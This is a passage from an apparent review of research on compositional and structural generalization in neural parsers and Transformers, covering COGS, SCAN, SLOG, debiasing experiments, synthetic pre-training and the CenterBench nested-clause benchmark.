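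Every row except LeAR's also uses an enlarged training set, with 100 examples instead of one for each word tested in the lexical cases. On the original set, the AM parser's overall score fell to 78.3%, about the same as BART's 77.5%, and varied widely between runs. The two models failed on different cases, though. The parser still averaged 89.6% on the structural cases, while its lexical score dropped to 76%. Its lexical errors typically had the right structure but the wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

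Weißenhorn and colleagues also trained BART to output plain syntax trees, in case the notation of COGS was the real obstacle. BART scored 1%, 4% and 8% on the three structural cases, against 84%, 95% and 98% for a parser that represents trees explicitly. Giving BART the correct tree as input and having it output the logical form did not help with structure either. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) reports the same pattern and concludes that the weakness is general.

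Built-in structure isn't always enough. Wei's parser got every lexical case right and failed only on phrases that modify a subject, where it scored 0%. Its grammatical operations are directional, so attaching a modified noun to the left of a verb is a different operation from attaching one to the right, and the training data included only the right-hand case. LeAR and the AM parser did better on these phrases, so the result depends on which structure the designers build in.

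### Transformers that learned the hardest case

For several years, attempts to make an ordinary Transformer solve the structural cases failed. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) cites two. Lake and Baroni used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns how to combine parts, and reached over 99% accuracy on the lexical cases but 0% on the structural ones. Petty and colleagues increased the depth to 32 layers, but accuracy on the structural cases stayed near zero.

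*ReCOGS* (2023) traces part of the failure to the way COGS numbers its variables. Each noun's variable is numbered by the noun's position in the sentence, so "cake" is `x1` in "The cake on the table burned". In training, only objects have modifiers like "on the table", and objects come late in the sentence. The network therefore never has to write a modifier for `x1`, and can learn that low-numbered variables don't take one. Adding filler words and moving some objects to the front of the sentence broke the link between low numbers and missing modifiers, and raised accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to 20.5%.

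Adding a new kind of phrase, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised accuracy to 24.7%. These phrases also put modifiers on low-numbered variables, which could explain the gain. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, tested that explanation by removing the new phrases from objects and leaving them in subjects. The low-numbered variables still had modifiers, but accuracy fell from 32.0% in their replication to 0.2%.

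Moisio and colleagues' explanation is that the network has to discover that subjects and objects are the same type of thing, a noun phrase. If "a cat on a mat" occurs only as an object, it could belong to a separate type. Each additional way of building a noun phrase that appears in both positions is evidence that anything that fits one position fits the other. They call the number of ways to build a type its type diversity.

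To test this, they trained small Transformers from scratch on versions of COGS with more and more kinds of noun phrase, but no version had a phrase like "on the table" in a subject. They also changed the output notation slightly. Each row keeps the changes from the row above and adds to them.

| Training data | Accuracy on subject phrases |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "eating a bone" in subjects | 6.2% |
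| The same phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row includes 60% more sentences than the original data, to match the largest of the other training sets, so the gains don't come from having more data. The tenses serve as a control because they add variety without adding noun phrases, and their effect was well within the variation between runs. The final step is less convincing than the earlier ones because its artificial phrases join two nouns with a made-up word, much as a preposition does, which makes the test similar to learning a new preposition. The natural additions alone reached about 70%, though results varied considerably between runs.

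Moisio and colleagues created 120 versions of SCAN of nearly equal size. They held out one verb, one way of combining a verb with a direction, and one way of ordering three phrases. Accuracy on each was 0–3% when the training data had few alternatives of the same type, and 60–90% when it had many. The structural cases were no harder than the lexical one. Adding diversity of other types could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in training, accuracy on the held-out verb fell from 93% to 76% as the number of extra verb–direction patterns rose from 0 to 90, because a training set of fixed size then had fewer examples of each.

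These results undermine the claim that a Transformer cannot learn structural generalisation, at least for subject phrases. They don't settle the two nesting cases, which Moisio and colleagues regard as practically impossible for ordinary Transformers because deeper nesting needs variable names that never occur in training. But BART also failed on nesting when its output was a syntax tree with no variables, so unseen names can't fully explain the failures.

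SLOG tests a wider range of structures. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) reports average SLOG scores of 77.6% for T5 and 70.8% for the AM parser. The parser did better than T5 on deeper nesting (99.9% against 71.1%), but much worse on questions and relative clauses that ask about a new part of the sentence (20.7% against 81.4%). T5's pre-training text contains most of these constructions, an advantage that COGS was designed to exclude. This advantage is useful to someone who needs a working parser, but it makes T5's score weak evidence about what the model could learn from the SLOG training set alone.

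### From SCAN to translation

SCAN is further from ordinary language than COGS. Bastings and colleagues warned in 2018 that a network can do well on SCAN by translating commands word by word. They also tried a translation version of the "jump" test, adding the made-up word "daxy" to English–French training data in a single sentence, "I am daxy". An ordinary recurrent network correctly translated 70.8% of new English sentences containing "daxy", so failing on "jump" doesn't imply failing on every new word in a real language.

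In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) asked whether changes that help on SCAN also help with translation. Convolutional networks do better than Transformers on the "jump" split, possibly because each convolutional layer takes input only from nearby words. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore made Transformers more local. They first added a gate, a single learned number per layer that scales down attention's contribution, and then tried several ways of favouring neighbouring words.

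| Model | "Jump" | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| With gate | 17.2% | 85.2% |
| Gate, convolution instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 38.4% |
| Gate, no attention beyond a fixed distance | 33.6% | 97.6% |
| Gate, learned preference by distance | 43.0% | 92.6% |

Convolution, the strictest restriction, lowered scores the most on "around right". The version that did best on "jump" learns how much to favour each distance but can still attend to any word. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Chaabouni and colleagues chose each model's settings using its test results.

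The last version, again trained from scratch, did about as well as the ordinary Transformer on a standard German–English translation dataset. Its BLEU scores were 3.6% to 13.1% higher than the Transformer's for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, where there was little training data.

A test closer to SCAN used the order of adjectives in French, where "specific" follows its noun and "new" precedes it. A collection of 1.6 million sentence pairs was filtered so that "response" appeared with "specific" but never with "new", although "new" appeared with many other nouns. Seven other nouns had similar gaps. On 659 sentences with the missing combinations, the modified Transformer did 14% better than the ordinary one. A translation only had to contain both the noun and the adjective to count as correct. When both appeared, their order was always right, and the usual mistake was to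 drop the adjective or replace it with a synonym. Some of those synonyms were good translations, so the score is a rough measure of compositional skill.

The benefit therefore carried over to real text, but only where data were scarce or the test differed from the training set. This is expected, because a rule that relies on the surroundings is usually right when training data are plentiful and resemble the test data.

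### What a narrower model loses

Restrictions can easily do more harm than good on ordinary translation. Latent graphs were useful with weak encoders, but those encoders still translated worse than an LSTM without a graph. There is also evidence that standard Transformers are already too narrow in one respect.

Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2019), in *Widening the Representation Bottleneck in Neural Machine Translation with Lexical Shortcuts*, start from the fact that a Transformer receives each word's embedding only at the bottom. If a higher layer needs to know the exact word, all the layers in between have to carry that information along, in vectors that must also hold the context. They added direct paths from the embeddings to every attention layer, with gates that decide how much each layer takes. (The "shortcuts" in their title are these connections, not rules that fail outside the training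 data.)

The best version improved translation by an average of 0.9 BLEU over five directions, with gains ranging from 0.6 (German to English) to 1.1 (English to Russian). Russian words change their endings with the context, so freeing up room for context may matter more for Russian. To check whether the direct paths do free up room, Emelin and colleagues trained classifiers to recover each word from each layer's vectors. The classifiers did worse with the direct paths in place, so the layers were carrying less information about word identity.

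Widening the model helped about as much as adding the paths. For English to German, the paths raised the standard model's average score from 31.0 to 32.0, but a larger model's only from 32.1 to 32.2. The larger model had more than twice as many parameters, so it presumably had enough room already. A narrow representation therefore does limit performance, but the effect depends on the size of the network, and a restriction that hurts a small model may be harmless in a large one.

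These results show that compressing everything to block a shortcut may also remove the words themselves. They aren't evidence against every design in this family. In the simpler version, the new path carries words without their context, as the lexicon beside an LSTM decoder does, and a path like that helped on SCAN and COGS.

A restriction can also reduce a model's reliance on the cue it targets and still not help. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) studied debiasing, which changes the training error so that a model gains less from a cue the designers know about. They planted two misleading cues in each of six datasets and targeted only one of the two with debiasing. The targeted cue was a particular word or number, and the other was a match between the two texts in each example.

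The table shows results for BERT before and after debiasing by reweighting, which gives less weight to examples that can be solved using the known cue. The first two columns of figures show how often the model's answer agreed with each cue, where 50% means the cue had no influence. The last column shows accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
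|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 98.6% → 50.1% | 53.4% → 59.0% | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 97.9% → 50.1% | 68.7% → 99.5% | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms or antonyms | 90.2% → 48.6% | 75.0% → 99.9% | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 84.7% → 49.2% | 63.7% → 90.4% | 100% → 99.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 92.4% → 47.4% | 72.7% → 100% | 50.2% → 51.1% |

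Debiasing removed the known cue every time. On the pronoun task, which requires common sense, BERT then followed the hidden cue on every example that contained it and was still guessing on the rest. Debiasing would have looked completely successful in an evaluation that checked only the known cue. On the easiest task, comparing two numbers, the model shifted much less towards using the hidden cue, because it could already do the task as intended.

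When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the known cue, removing it raised accuracy on the number comparison from 86.7% to 95.5% but left the divisibility and pronoun tasks at chance. Blocking a shortcut can therefore help only when the model is able to learn the intended rule. The datasets had at most two planted cues each, and natural data may contain many more. DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger pre-trained model, behaved the same way, but Ravichander and colleagues didn't test models that learn from a few examples in a prompt.

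Debiasing isn't a bottleneck in the strict sense because it doesn't hide any information. But a bottleneck that hides one cue has the same weakness if another cue remains. For example, removing names from a claim still leaves its grammatical pattern as a cue.

### Changing the data instead

Moisio and colleagues got their gains without changing the network, and other researchers have tried the same approach with pre-trained models. Lindemann, Koller and Titov gave T5 an extra stage of pre-training on synthetic grammatical exercises. A program parsed 2.1 million English sentences and assigned a random operation to each of several grammatical relations. For "Mary saw a cat", the instructions might be to put the subject in brackets and move the object to the front, which gives "a cat saw ( nsubj Mary )". The model receives the sentence and the instructions but not the parse, so it has to infer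 which word is the subject.

They then fine-tuned the model on real tasks.

| Task | T5 | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive, 100 examples | 40.2% | 57.9% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases, 100 examples | 34.4% | 53.8% |
| SLOG, all cases | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| SLOG, modifiers in new positions | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| SLOG, questions and relative clauses about a new part | 81.4% | 47.6% |
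| Flight questions (ATIS), familiar lengths | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Flight questions, longer logical forms | 32.0% | 38.4% |

Training on parsing was not enough by itself. When Lindemann and colleagues trained T5 to write out parse trees instead, it scored 45.0% on passives and fell to 27.5% on the longer flight questions. They also found attention heads that look up the instruction for a particular relation. After fine-tuning on new synthetic exercises, switching off the relevant heads lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, so the model was reusing what it had already learned.

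On the flight questions, the extra pre-training brought T5 most of the way to the score of an earlier bottleneck model on longer forms, and lowered T5's score on familiar lengths by only 1.3 points. The bottleneck model, which predicts tokens first and their order second, still did slightly better on the longer forms but scored 8.9 points below plain T5 on familiar lengths. However, the extra pre-training also led to a large drop on one group of SLOG cases, which shows that pre-training on synthetic data can push a model towards the wrong rule.

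Data in a different form can also break a shortcut. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer Transformer from scratch on a look-up task. The input might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. When asked for the red item, the model should answer A. It can find the answer by matching the words or by remembering positions, such as that red came first.

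With up to eight objects, as in training, the model was always right. With more, its accuracy averaged 37.2%, and its internal vectors showed that it had relied almost entirely on positions. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on pictures of the shapes. An object can be anywhere in a picture, so its place in the token sequence gives little information about it. After a final training stage on mostly text, the model scored 69.5% on long text inputs, though it had never trained on more than eight objects at a time.

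Pictures take up many tokens, so part of this gain could come from practice with longer inputs. Inserting meaningless tokens into the text, without pictures, produced well over half of the gain, raising the score to 57.5%. Pictures and meaningless tokens together raised it to 83.6%, so the pictures helped beyond making the inputs longer.

The same pattern appears in large pre-trained models. On look-up questions in plain text, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B, a version that also handles images, scored 76.0%. Buzeta and colleagues found that the image-trained versions rely less on position. But they compared the models as released, so other differences between the versions could also have contributed.

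Neither remedy tells a designer which examples are missing from a dataset. Pruthi and colleagues measure one kind of gap, which they call a shift in module coverage. Suppose a task applies two functions, `sort` and `filter`, one after the other. If `sort` comes first in 90% of training examples but in 10% of test examples, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76

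If both orders are equally common in training and testing, it is zero.

Their main experiments used three-layer Transformers trained from scratch on sequences of up to six functions. As the divergence grew, accuracy fell steadily, whether models gave only the final answer or wrote out every step. Step-by-step models had been nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length, so writing out the steps helps models handle new combinations of functions but not functions in unfamiliar places.

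Coverage can also make a model look better than it is, because extra training data can make the test less new. The small models that gave only the final answer relied on equivalent sequences from training, and reached roughly 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent there. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters when it predicted the output of real programs. Fine-tuning helped considerably if the training set contained other programs that computed the same function, and very little otherwise.

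### Nested clauses and plausible meanings

English sentences mostly branch to the right, which keeps a verb close to its subject, so a model can often match the two by distance. This fails when one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", where "that the dog chased" separates "meowed" from its subject, "cat". *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that such sentences in the training data lead a language model to tend toward rules based on hierarchy rather than word order.

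*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested large pre-trained models on the same construction. A model can answer "Who chased the cat?" without using grammar if it has learned that dogs chase cats. The paper's benchmark, CenterBench, therefore includes both plausible sentences and implausible ones with the same structure, in which verbs are matched with unlikely nouns, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The benchmark contains 360 sentences, with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions.

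In tests, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did worse as the nesting became deeper. Their scores fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference up to two nested clauses. Beyond that, the models did better on plausible sentences, and with six clauses the average gap was over nine points.

The effect depended on the question.

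| Question | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| What did X do? | 78.8% | 51.2% |
| Who did this to X? | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| What was the consequence of X's involvement? | 14.8% | 20.4% |

Familiar associations seem to have led the models to the wrong answer on the last question, which requires following a chain of events. Madhusudan and colleagues also report median gaps, across all combinations of depth and question type, of 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude. These medians make the effect look more uniform than it was. Claude's average gap over the same combinations was only about eight points, so some question types must have had large gaps in the opposite direction.

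The two kinds of sentence also differ in wording, which may explain some of the gap. They don't always use the same nouns, and many implausible verbs come with a preposition. This produces strings such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied", which are harder to divide into verbs than "hit bumped fell over".

Letting the models reason before answering helped a great deal. With six nested clauses, Claude's accuracy on the easiest questions, which cover the first two rows of the table, rose from 80.9% to 94.6% for plausible sentences and from 43.0% to 91.9% for implausible ones. The gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank from 38 points to under three. Claude still got only about 60% of the hardest questions right. For DeepSeek and Gemini, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences than with implausible ones. In one case, Gemini's reasoning text showed it choosing the verb that made sense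 over the one the grammar required.

People also make mistakes on these sentences. In a pilot study, 24 volunteers each read one sentence, and their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% with one nested clause to 39% with three, then rose to 72% with four. Each sentence had only three readers, so the results are weak evidence of how people compare with the models.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The large gains from reasoning suggest that the earlier failures didn't reflect a fixed limit of the Transformer. Without written reasoning, the models relied on what usually happens between dogs and cats, but they could often recover the structure when they worked through it in writing.
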